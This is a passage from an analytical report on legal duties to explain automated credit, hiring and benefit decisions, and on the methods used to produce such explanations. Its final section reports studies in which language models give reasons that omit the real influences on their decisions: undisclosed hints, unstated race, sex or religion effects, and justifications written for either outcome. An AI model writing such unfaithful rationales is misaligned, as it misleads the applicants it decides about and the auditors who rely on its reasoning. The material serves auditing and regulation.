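In its February 2025 judgment in C-203/22, the Court said that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful to the process used, so a convincing account of how credit scoring usually works would not be enough. The Court tied this duty to the right to contest a decision, which would be hard to use effectively if the explanation were false.

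The explanation must also be concise, so a detailed description of every step is not acceptable. This requirement is sensible, but it makes accuracy harder when a model combines hundreds of variables, because any explanation short enough to read will leave most of them out. The Court did not say how much a company may omit before the explanation stops describing what the company did.

The judgment gives regulators a better chance than applicants of checking a company's explanation, because the company must submit disputed trade secrets to an authority or court. Austrian law had generally denied access to information that would endanger a business secret, but the Court ruled that a country cannot decide in advance to refuse access. An authority that receives this material could compare the explanation with the model, although the judgment does not require it to. Companies that violate these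 rights face fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and people can claim compensation for any damage.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that are solely automated. A bank might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each loan refusal. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a similar argument from Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic and ordered Uber to explain the decisions. But if an employee really does weigh the evidence, Article 22 does not apply, even if the model's score was the most important part of that evidence.

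### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. It lets people ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the main elements of a decision and of the role an AI system played in it. The right covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or help decide who gets public benefits. The decision does not have to be solely automated, but it must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and they must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

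The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both Article 86 and the main rules on these high-risk systems. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the main rules to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so on a literal reading it already applies. But the postponed chapter also defines which systems are high-risk, so a company that receives a request for an explanation before December 2027 can argue that it does not yet have a high-risk system to explain.

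Article 86 also requires less than the GDPR does. Suppose a bank writes that its AI system produced a risk score, which an employee considered alongside the applicant's payslips before deciding that her income was too unstable. The letter describes the system's role and the main elements of the employee's decision, but not which factors produced the score. If the employee's opinion of her income came from the score, the letter leaves out what mattered most. The text does not settle whether such a letter is enough, and a strict court could require more because the explanation has to be meaningful.

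The consequences of a bad explanation are uncertain too. People can complain to the national authority that supervises AI systems. But Article 86 is not on the AI Act's list of duties that carry standard fines for companies using high-risk systems, so the penalty depends largely on national law.

### Reasons from public bodies

Public bodies often face stricter duties to give reasons, because courts need those reasons to review their decisions. Since the 1940s, American courts have judged federal agencies' decisions by the reasons the agency gave when it acted, and they do not accept better reasons that its lawyers offer later.

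The reasons must also be genuine. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed the Trump administration's plan to ask about citizenship in the census. The Commerce Secretary said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question from the start and had looked for a department to request it. The Court accepted that a citizenship question could be lawful, but it called the stated reason "contrived" and sent the decision back. So an agency can lose for giving a false reason, even if a true reason for the same decision would have been acceptable.

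Idaho used a formula to set budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. In 2011 many budgets fell sharply. The state's letters did not explain why, and the state initially refused to disclose the formula, which it called a trade secret.

Medicaid rules require a state to give someone notice with specific reasons before reducing their benefits, and the Constitution requires fair procedures. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal judge stopped a state's benefit cuts in 2012 because the notices were inadequate, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. Once the families' lawyers could examine the formula used to set budgets, they learned that the state had discarded about two thirds of the records collected to build it because of errors and gaps. In 2016 the judge held that the formula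 was so unreliable that using it violated due process. The demand for reasons had exposed a problem with the formula as a whole, which accurate individual letters might never have mentioned.

Some European courts have gone further and restricted which models a public body may use. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council ruled that officials may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm unless they can explain, in detail and intelligibly, how it treated the person. This excludes algorithms that revise their own rules without the public body's control and approval. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice set a similar limit on screening air passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. It barred self-learning systems that change the assessment criteria without human review, partly because it might be impossible to understand why such a system had flagged someone, and that person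 would then struggle to challenge the result in court.

These rulings avoid the problem of checking an explanation by barring models that nobody could explain. Such a bar is easier to justify for the state than for a private company, because the state can often use a simpler rule and people cannot escape its decisions by going to a competitor.

### Which laws require a true reason

Some of these laws might accept a general description of the system, while others require the reasons for the particular decision.

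| Law | What the person must receive | Would a general description be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The principal reasons, from factors "actually considered or scored" | No |
| FCRA, for credit | Any credit score used, and the key factors that lowered it | No, but the factors explain only the score |
| FCRA, for jobs | A copy of the report before rejection | The Act requires no reason |
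| Connecticut's hiring law | The tool's name, purpose and data, and how it assesses them | Probably |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Possibly |
| US Medicaid rules | The specific reasons for reducing benefits | No |

Regulators have mostly punished companies for giving too little explanation. In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after its software refused a credit card to a customer with a high income and a good credit score. When he asked why, the bank sent only general information about its scoring process. Hamburg's authority fined another financial company €492,000 in 2025 for similar failures. An authority can detect this kind of violation by reading the company's letter, without access to the model.

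Inaccurate reasons are harder to find, and examples involving models are rare. In January 2025 the CFPB reported that its examiners had told some credit card lenders to test whether their methods of selecting reasons were accurate. That July, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender that had used an algorithmic underwriting model. The state mainly alleged discrimination, but it also alleged that Earnest's denial notices were inaccurate.

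The clearest case of false reasons involved a lender's employees. In 2023 the CFPB ordered Citibank to pay $25.9 million because employees had singled out credit card applicants whose surnames suggested Armenian descent and invented other reasons for refusing them. Supervisors had told staff not to discuss the practice in writing, but some did anyway. According to the bureau's order, one employee who wanted to refuse such an applicant asked a colleague to "gimme some reasons I can use". A lender whose software picks the wrong reason will have no such message in its files, so an investigator would have to test the model.

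## How a model's decision is explained and how faithfulness is measured

A lender that uses software to pick its reasons for refusing an applicant must choose a method, and two sound methods can give different reasons for the same refusal. More computing power can reduce the differences that come from approximation, but not those that depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with.

### From scorecards to post-hoc explanations

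A lender that uses a conventional scorecard can easily find the reasons for a decision. As Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) explain in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, the lender sorts each characteristic, such as missed payments or the share of available credit in use, into categories. It gives each category a value that reflects how common the category is among people who defaulted, relative to people who repaid. It then multiplies these values by fitted weights and adds up the results, so it can see which characteristics lowered an applicant's score the most. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), scorecards of this kind were the industry default by the 1990s, and nothing has displaced them in regulated retail lending.

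A scorecard values each characteristic separately. Using 85% of a credit limit gets the same number of points for a borrower with a spotless fifteen-year record as for one with a two-year record and recent missed payments. Gradient-boosted trees, which add together the outputs of many small decision trees, can count that 85% differently for the two borrowers. A characteristic then no longer has a fixed number of points, so the lender has to work out the reasons for a decision afterwards with a separate method, which produces a post-hoc explanation.

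### One refusal with two principal reasons

Suppose the mortgage lender used a simple model. It takes an applicant's income in thousands of dollars, subtracts her debt ratio (yearly debt payments as a percentage of income), and approves anyone who scores at least 20. The woman with the letter earns $40,000 and has a debt ratio of 40%, so she scores 0.

To say which factor mattered more, the lender has to compare her with someone. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, set out a method that they developed at the American bank Wells Fargo. In a model that only adds and subtracts, a factor's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant and the reference:

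Eₖ = bₖ(xₖ − rₖ)

Here bₖ is the weight of factor k, xₖ is the applicant's value and rₖ is the reference's value. The weight is 1 for income and −1 for the debt ratio.

| Reference | Income | Debt ratio | Score | Contribution of income | Contribution of debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 70 | 35 | 35 | −30 | −5 |
| Approved applicant near the cut-off | 45 | 20 | 25 | −5 | −20 |

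A rejected credit applicant's main problem is her income when she is compared with the average applicant, but her debt when she is compared with someone who narrowly passed. Both calculations are exact, and in each the contributions add up to the whole gap between her score and the one it is compared with. The commentary to Regulation B gives comparisons of both kinds as examples of acceptable methods, so the lender could lawfully send her a letter giving either reason. Depending on which letter she received, she would try to earn more or to pay off her debts.

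*The Explanation Game* (2019) traces many of the disagreements between explanation methods to this choice of reference. Sudjianto and Burakov measured the effect of this choice in a simulation of credit applicants. They compared each refused applicant with 50 randomly chosen people who had narrowly passed, and then with the 50 narrow passers whom the model treated as most similar. The leading reason for refusal changed for 32% of refused applicants. Errors in the model had a much smaller effect. When they replaced the fitted model with the true risk formula they had written for the simulation, the leading reason changed for 7% of applicants.

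In one case, selected because the change was unusually large, the applicant had a recent serious missed payment and was using 53% of the available credit. The randomly chosen passers also used 53% on average, but few had missed payments as serious as the applicant's, so missed payments became the leading reason. The similar passers had all missed payments too but used only 27% of their credit, so credit use became the leading reason. The random comparison also counted the applicant's 24-year-old credit file as a disadvantage, because the simulation deliberately treats young files as less risky when credit use is high. This reason is faithful to the model, but few readers would find it plausible.

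### Shapley values

Dividing a score among factors is harder when the factors interact. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a model in which a short credit history and heavy credit use raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points when they occur together, but not at all when either occurs alone. An explanation could attribute all 4 points to either factor.

The usual solution is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from a cooperative game among its players. The method starts with the reference applicant and switches one factor at a time to the refused applicant's value, recording how much the score changes at each step. If credit history switches first, it adds 0 and credit use then adds 4. In the other order, credit use adds 0 and history adds 4. Averaging the two orders gives each factor 2. With K factors, the value for factor k is

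φₖ = Σ [|S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K!] × [v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of factors other than k, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The model's score is v(S) when the factors in S have the refused applicant's values and the rest have the reference's. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the factors in S switch before k.

This version, with a single reference, is called Baseline Shapley. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) introduced it, and Nair and colleagues adapted it to credit refusals. The lender needs only the model, the application and the reference, and gets one number per factor. It has to run the model on only 64 combinations for six factors, but on more than a million for 20.

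SHAP, a popular family of methods, usually estimates Shapley values by sampling, and it compares the applicant with a set of background records instead of one reference. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that the sampling can change the reasons given for a decision. They ran the same SHAP procedure twice on one model and one loan application, which the model refused with high confidence. The top three factors in the first run were the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In the second run, they were savings, the applicant's checking account and credit history.

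A lender can reduce this problem by using more background records, but that takes more computing time. With 100 background records, Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one high-end graphics processor to explain 9,000 decisions. Before putting the reasons in a letter, a lender should at least rerun the method to see whether they change.

### Local approximations and counterfactuals

Another method, LIME, creates many slightly altered copies of an application and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and reports the formula's coefficients as the explanation. For the simple mortgage model, the coefficients would show that each extra $1,000 of income adds a point to the score and each extra percentage point of debt ratio removes one. This is correct, but it does not show whether the applicant's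 income or her debt ratio did more to keep her below the cut-off.

Nair and colleagues reject LIME for credit refusals when the refused applicant and the approved reference are far apart, because a straight-line formula that fits near one may not fit near the other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that LIME is unstable, since small changes to an input can produce a different explanation for the same prediction.

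Counterfactual explanations, which Wachter and colleagues proposed for lending, describe how an application would have to change to be approved. The software searches for a nearby application that the model would approve and reports the difference, without dividing up the score. The woman with the letter needs 20 more points. She could get them with an income of $60,000, with a debt ratio of 20%, or with both an income of $50,000 and a debt ratio of 30%. Which change is smallest depends on how many dollars of income count as equal to one percentage point of debt ratio, which can't be determined from the model.

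The $60,000 figure also assumes that her debt ratio would stay at 40% as her income rose. If her yearly debt payments stayed at $16,000 instead, the ratio would fall as she earned more, and about $51,250 would be enough. The $60,000 figure is poor advice, even though it describes the model accurately. Sudjianto and Burakov deal with a similar problem by changing linked inputs, such as a card's balance and limit, together.

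### Three measures that disagree

An auditor with several explanations of a decision might hope to measure which is the most faithful. Shanklin and colleagues compare three established measures, all of which use s(x), the strength of the model's support for its decision about application x.

Infidelity treats an explanation's numbers as predictions. The auditor changes the application, uses the numbers to predict how far the score will move, and averages the squared errors:

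infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here I is the change to the application and φ·I is the predicted effect on the score. Lower is better.

The other two measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, are based only on which inputs the explanation names. To measure sufficiency, the auditor keeps the named inputs, removes the rest, and records how far the score falls. A small fall is good, because it means the named inputs are nearly enough to produce the decision. To measure comprehensiveness, the auditor removes only the named inputs and again records the fall. In this test a large fall is good, because it means the decision depended on those inputs.

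Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four inputs and a score of 20 for the decision, then compared three explanations of that decision.

| Explanation | Inputs named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different explanation highest. A has a perfect infidelity score because its numbers exactly match the effect of removing each input alone, but the two inputs it names produce a score of only 1 by themselves. B scores better than C on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness, so an auditor could call either one more faithful.

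The example shows that such reversals can happen, but it doesn't establish how common they are. Shanklin and colleagues think they occur because a list of reasons can be read in more than one way. "Your debt and your missed payments" could mean that the lender would have approved the loan without these problems, or that these problems alone were enough for a refusal. An explanation can be faithful on one reading and unfaithful on the other, so the auditor has to decide which reading matters before choosing a measure.

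A good score on any of these measures is also weak evidence about whether a model discriminates. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a language model to predict alleged violations in human rights cases, then tried to reduce its stereotyping. This worsened sufficiency in all five training runs but left the disparities between groups about the same. An auditor relying on the explanations would have noticed a change in the model and might have wrongly concluded that its treatment of the groups had changed too.

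### What credit law settles about the choice

Shanklin and colleagues apply their argument to the Wells Fargo procedure. The procedure groups related inputs into factors that the bank can name in a denial letter, uses Baseline Shapley to divide the difference in score between the refused applicant and an approved reference among those factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

They argue that the legal setting supports a reference close to the cut-off. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, and one of the commentary's examples uses people at or slightly above the passing score. Such a reference also serves the notice's purpose of educating applicants by showing them where they fell short. Nair and colleagues allow this choice, but their own illustration uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each input. They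 also report that lenders commonly choose a reference with the best or nearly the best values.

Comparing the woman with the letter to applicants near the cut-off would make debt the principal reason. That answer is more useful, but the commentary's other example, comparison with the average of all applicants, remains lawful. Using a reference near the cut-off also leaves some discretion. Both of Sudjianto and Burakov's comparison groups had narrowly passed, yet the leading reason changed for about a third of refused applicants depending on which group was used.

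The law gives even less guidance on interactions. In the example with a short credit history and heavy credit use, each factor gets a Shapley value of 2. Suppose missed payments add 3 to the same applicant's risk and recent applications for credit add 2.5. A letter with two reasons would name missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the credit-use figure were wrong, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

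The lender could instead rank factors by how much correcting each one alone would help, but this fails in other cases. If a model applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place. Neither factor would then appear in the letter, although together they caused the penalty. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice are relevant to the choice of method but do not provide a rule for making it.

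### Why lenders may choose the safest reason

The freedom to choose among explanations matters less when everyone involved wants the same thing. A developer looking for a fault in a model, for example, has every reason to use the most informative explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, contrast this with a refused loan, where the bank knows that the applicant may use the explanation against it. They argue that a complicated model generally has no unique true reason against which to check the explanation the bank chooses. The bank also picks the method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself. For each person in a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations.

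In the mortgage example, income and debt ratio are both accurate reasons for the decision, but a lender that wanted to avoid arguments might prefer to cite income. The applicant stated her income herself, so she is unlikely to dispute it. If the letter cited her debt ratio, she might check her credit file, find a loan that she had already repaid, and challenge the decision.

*When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) warns that explanations can mislead by accident or by design, with a grey area in between. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) found that even auditors with full access to the procedure often cannot tell whether a provider picked a convenient explanation, because honest explanations also vary widely. It recommends standard, reproducible procedures over trying to detect cherry-picking.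 A lender could, for example, fix its method, reference group and random settings before it sees any applications. Regulators would have to add such a requirement to Regulation B.

Baseline Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's scores for the applicant and the baseline, and rerunning the model shows whether a counterfactual is true. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that post-hoc explanations cannot support a genuine challenge because they have no formal relationship to the reasoning that produced the decision. These explanations describe the model, but the lender can choose which accurate description to send.

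### The case for interpretable models

Many researchers would rather avoid post-hoc explanations. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read, such as short scoring systems or small decision trees. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) summarises the argument that a post-hoc method only approximates a black box and may misrepresent it, while an interpretable model can perform comparably if the data are well prepared and the inputs are meaningful. It also cites a comparison in which interpretable models predicted reoffending just as well.

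Some evidence from credit scoring points the other way. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring* cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods, in which models that combine many simpler ones gained 3 to 5 points in AUC, a common measure of accuracy. AUC is the percentage chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid. Such a gain could be worth a lot of money to a large lender. But the benchmark is more than ten years old, and interpretable methods have improved too. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) argues that the trade-off is not fundamental, and that training a model to explain itself faithfully can make it more accurate.

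*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports Rudin's view that anyone who claims an interpretable model would be less accurate should have to prove it. It adds that the claim of equal accuracy also needs testing. Both points are reasonable, and a lender can settle the question for its own customers by building an interpretable model and an opaque one and comparing their accuracy on past loans.

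Even with an interpretable model, it can be unclear which reason is the principal one. The mortgage model in the example is very simple, and it still produced two answers. But the lender could send the applicant the rule itself instead of choosing between them. If she knew that her income in thousands minus her debt ratio had to reach 20, she could check the decision and work out every way to pass. A scorecard with a dozen characteristics might still fit on one page. Lenders may object that applicants would game a published formula, but this is less of a worry when the inputs are hard to fake and improving them actually lowers the risk.

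### Explanation cards

Organisations that keep their opaque models could at least say how far an explanation holds. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a card to the explanation that does this. In its example, a bank tells a 32-year-old applicant with $4,000 in her account that it would approve her if she had $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years, assuming that she would also be approved with more than $14,000 and that being 34 by then will not matter. With a complicated model, either assumption could be wrong even though the bank's statement was true.

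The sample card is based on a decision tree trained on German credit data. It advises a refused applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, any larger amount will also work, provided that the applicant does not open a checking account, and housing and other credits make no difference. The card warns that a change of job or in the number of dependants could alter the result. It also states that the model refuses similar applicants under 26.5 years old for the same reason.

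The condition about the checking account is odd, and an ordinary counterfactual would not have included it. An applicant or regulator who read the card could ask the bank to justify the condition. The card also makes the bank responsible for explaining what follows from its advice, so the applicant doesn't have to guess.

Günther and colleagues suggest that the cards could help suppliers comply with Article 13 of the AI Act. From December 2027, that article will require suppliers of many high-risk systems to give the organisations that use them enough information to interpret the results. A bank could then draw on the card when an applicant requests an explanation under Article 86.

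The cards have limits. The bank still chooses which counterfactual to put on the card, so it could choose a stable one that is unlikely to cause trouble. Cards for SHAP are much more technical, and the sample card is a set of graphs for a doctor. If a model is too erratic, the card can only carry a warning that the explanation does not support the conclusions people would naturally draw. Günther and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether the cards reduce misunderstandings.

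## Reasons written by language models

A lender that decides applications with a language model can get reasons without SHAP or a reference applicant, because the model can write them. It may write a chain of thought (reasoning text before the answer) or an explanation requested afterwards. Either can read like a good underwriter's notes. But a Shapley value at least comes from running the model on altered applications, whereas these reasons are just more text from the same model, and the way it writes them doesn't guarantee that they are true.

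### How the reasons and the decision come apart

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and each choice depends on all the text before it. When it writes "refuse", that text includes both the application and the model's own reasoning. An applicant's race can therefore influence the decision directly. It can also influence the decision through the reasoning, by making the model more likely to call a debt alarming instead of manageable. In that case the reasoning does lead to the decision, but it omits the influence of race.

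In an example from Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed a loan application from a 55-year-old janitor with an income of $156,564 and a credit score of 567. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model called his income exceptionally high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected the application. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the loan. A sensible underwriter might have written either rationale. A lender could turn the first into a letter saying that it could not verify his income, and the applicant would have no reason to suspect that his race had mattered.

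*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) suggests that a chain of thought is more likely to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, as it may on harder problems. A model does not need several paragraphs of reasoning to accept or reject a résumé, so it can easily write a justification for a choice it would have made anyway. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study that probed models' internal activity and found that some settled on an answer early and kept writing reasoning.

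A further weakness of explanations requested afterwards is that, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, a model produces them by the same process as the answer, with no access to information about how that process went. It can reread the application and its decision and write a justification that fits both.

Language models can write justifications for decisions they never made. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave five models short scenarios about hiring, credit, medical triage and legal risk. Each scenario stated a decision for the model to justify. Veldanda then asked for a justification of the opposite decision on the same facts, and the models gave one every time except for four technical failures.

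More capable models may still be better at predicting what would change their decisions. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit an input so that their own decision would change, and larger models succeeded more often. But prompts that guided the model with a rationale led to smaller edits that looked more like a person's and changed the decision less often. A lender that tunes its prompts until the explanations look plausible could make them less faithful.

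### Whether models disclose a hint

To measure disclosure, researchers need to know what influenced an answer, and the easiest way is to plant the influence themselves. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes and extends a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed the answer, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought disclosed it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it, so a detailed rationale is not more likely to be complete. When training led models to exploit hints more often, they disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

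Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and disclosed the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with a model's size. Models disclosed the hint 79.4% of the time when the answer was said to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% when it was attributed to a Stanford professor, and 35.5% when they were told that they had given it themselves in an earlier conversation.

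Young also retested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8% instead of 39%, probably because the hints were more explicit and the grading was more generous, and possibly because the model had changed. These results therefore should not be read as steady progress since 2025. Under a second grading method, which accepted certain key phrases as disclosure, the overall rate was 82.6% and the rate for the professor hint was 97.3%. Much of the disagreement is about whether a model discloses an influence when it mentions the professor, or only when it says that it relied on the professor's opinion. A refused applicant would need to know what the model relied on, not just what it mentioned.

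The final answer usually contains much less than the chain of thought. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that about 87.5% of chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Some loss is natural because answers are shorter, but the answer is the part a lender would most likely paste into a letter. A regulator who wants the model's reasons should therefore ask for the reasoning text as well.

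Planted hints are crude evidence about lending, and a model may more readily report an instruction-like sentence than a preference it acquired in training. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that hints also become less informative as models improve, because a model that ignores the hint has no influence to disclose. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, it acknowledged that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

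### Hiring decisions that never mention race or sex

Karvonen and Marks tested two influences that employers worry about, race and sex. They gave models real résumés, changed the candidates' names and pronouns to signal each, and told the models not to discriminate. With a bare prompt, the gaps in interview rates were small. When the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap between Black and White candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B. Across the models, the largest gaps reached 12 points, and they always favoured Black and female candidates.

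When the prompt included details about Meta, three leading models of the time showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points if they answered only yes or no. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but the gaps returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Asking for reasons can therefore change the decision, so an auditor who adds that request to the prompt may be testing a different system from the one the employer used.

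Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but found no justification that mentioned race or sex. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which in one setting chose Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed with the candidate's race or sex for 63 résumés, but they found no acknowledgment of either in its reasoning. Some of those changes may have been random, leaving nothing to disclose. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though, and if the model had disclosed the influence of race or sex even 5% of the time, there would have been only about a 4% chance of seeing no disclosures in 63 cases.

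Removing names would not have solved the problem. The researchers took anonymous résumés and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly White one, such as Emory. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges' groups. Something else about the colleges could have caused this preference, so the researchers altered the internal activity of four open models to neutralise the patterns that corresponded to race. The gap fell below 2.5 points in most cases, which is good evidence that the models were responding to race.

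Derek Mobley, who is suing Workday, also has Morehouse on his résumé, but these results do not show that such software would have helped him. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that the direction of the gap can depend on the job advertisement. Non-White candidates did better when it used inclusive wording and worse when it used coded language about cultural fit. In any case, Title VII protects White and male applicants too.

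### Searching for influences nobody suspected

Karvonen and Marks had to decide in advance to test race and sex. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for influences, so that an auditor would not have to guess them. They looked for unverbalized biases, which they define as factors that shift the model's decisions by more than chance would explain and that the model cites as a reason in no more than 30% of the decisions that flip when the factor is changed. Repeating a fact from the application does not count as citing it, but dismissing it as irrelevant does. They call any systematic influence a bias, whether or not it is unfair.

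The search begins with 30 applications from a dataset. A language model reads them and suggests factors that might sway a biased person, without seeing any of the tested model's decisions. Another model writes two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without it, and a third rejects the factor if the versions differ in other ways. This check removed 42% of the suggested factors. The system also drops any factor that the tested model cites in more than 30% of its ordinary answers.

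It then runs the tested model on about 200 pairs, doubles the number at each stage, and gives up early on factors that look hopeless. Pairs that get the same decision twice reveal nothing about the direction of an influence, so McNemar's test uses only the pairs that flip. In its simplest form it is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

where b is the number of pairs that the model approves only with the factor, and c is the number that it approves only without it. If the factor has no effect, flips should be about equally common in each direction. Testing a hundred factors at the usual 5% level would produce about five false alarms, so the system divides 5% by the number of factors it tests.

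In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a difference of about 93 decisions across 2,500 applications. The reported probability of a result this strong by chance is just under one in a million (z of about 5), which implies that the decision flipped in about 350 pairs, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. The model cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped decisions, far below the 30% limit.

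The 130 flips in the other direction are a reason to be cautious about individual examples. The researchers sampled one answer per version, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, so many flips probably had nothing to do with religion. The test is strong evidence that religion influenced the model's decisions overall, but it cannot show that religion caused any particular refusal, including the one in the paper.

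#### What the search found

The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. Three came from Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3), and the others were Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They found 52 unverbalized biases, with an average effect of 3.4 percentage points and a maximum of 6.0. Excluding Grok, all 22 results for sex favoured women and all 21 for race, ethnicity or religion favoured minorities. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this.

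Both Gemma models favored loan applications written in formal English and those without grammatical errors, but their explanations rarely mentioned either preference. No statute protects casual writers, but a lender that marks applicants down for imperfect English may disadvantage immigrants, which could lead to a claim of national origin discrimination.

These effects are small and need careful interpretation. A third of the 95% confidence intervals include zero, but this overstates the uncertainty because the researchers used a formula for two independent samples, which ignores the pairing that makes McNemar's test sensitive. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a separate audit of hiring, lending and triage in which ties and preferences for a particular order were about as large as the demographic effects. Arcuschin and colleagues' models judged one application at a time, which avoids the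 problem of order. When the researchers planted biases, the system found 34 of 40 secret ones and correctly set aside all 40 that the model had been told to state openly.

#### What the models did mention

A model's written reasoning often mentions what influenced its decision, especially when the influence is large. In the hiring task, changing a candidate's location from the employer's city to a distant country changed the acceptance rate by 20 points, and the reasoning always mentioned location. For QwQ-32B on loans, Arcuschin and colleagues report that the reasoning mentioned 96 of 99 significant influences. Their breakdown of the same run suggests that only 74 of those 99 factors had a significant effect, and that the reasoning mentioned 71 of them. On either count, it mentioned more than 95% of the significant influences.

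A factor counts as cited once it appears in more than 30% of flipped decisions. A model could therefore omit a factor from two thirds of the rationales where it mattered, and the factor would still count as cited. How often a model cites a factor also depends on the task. In one hiring test, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points and the model cited it 79% of the time. In flipped loan decisions, Gemma 3 12B cited it only 1% of the time.

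Grok's reasoning mentioned race and sex far more often than the other models' reasoning did. In admissions, it sometimes cited an applicant's background as a reason to admit them. In lending, it sometimes called the applicant's background irrelevant. That may be true, but a regulator can't accept it on trust, because a model's decision can still depend on a factor that its reasoning dismisses.

Training a model to reason at length did little to reduce unverbalized biases on the loan task. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with an ordinary model built from the same base, and each had three such biases. Other researchers had found a larger difference with planted hints, which reasoning models disclosed in 59% of cases and ordinary models in 7%. Models seem more likely to disclose a planted hint, such as a professor's advice, than a preference of their own.

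### Explanations as predictions of behaviour

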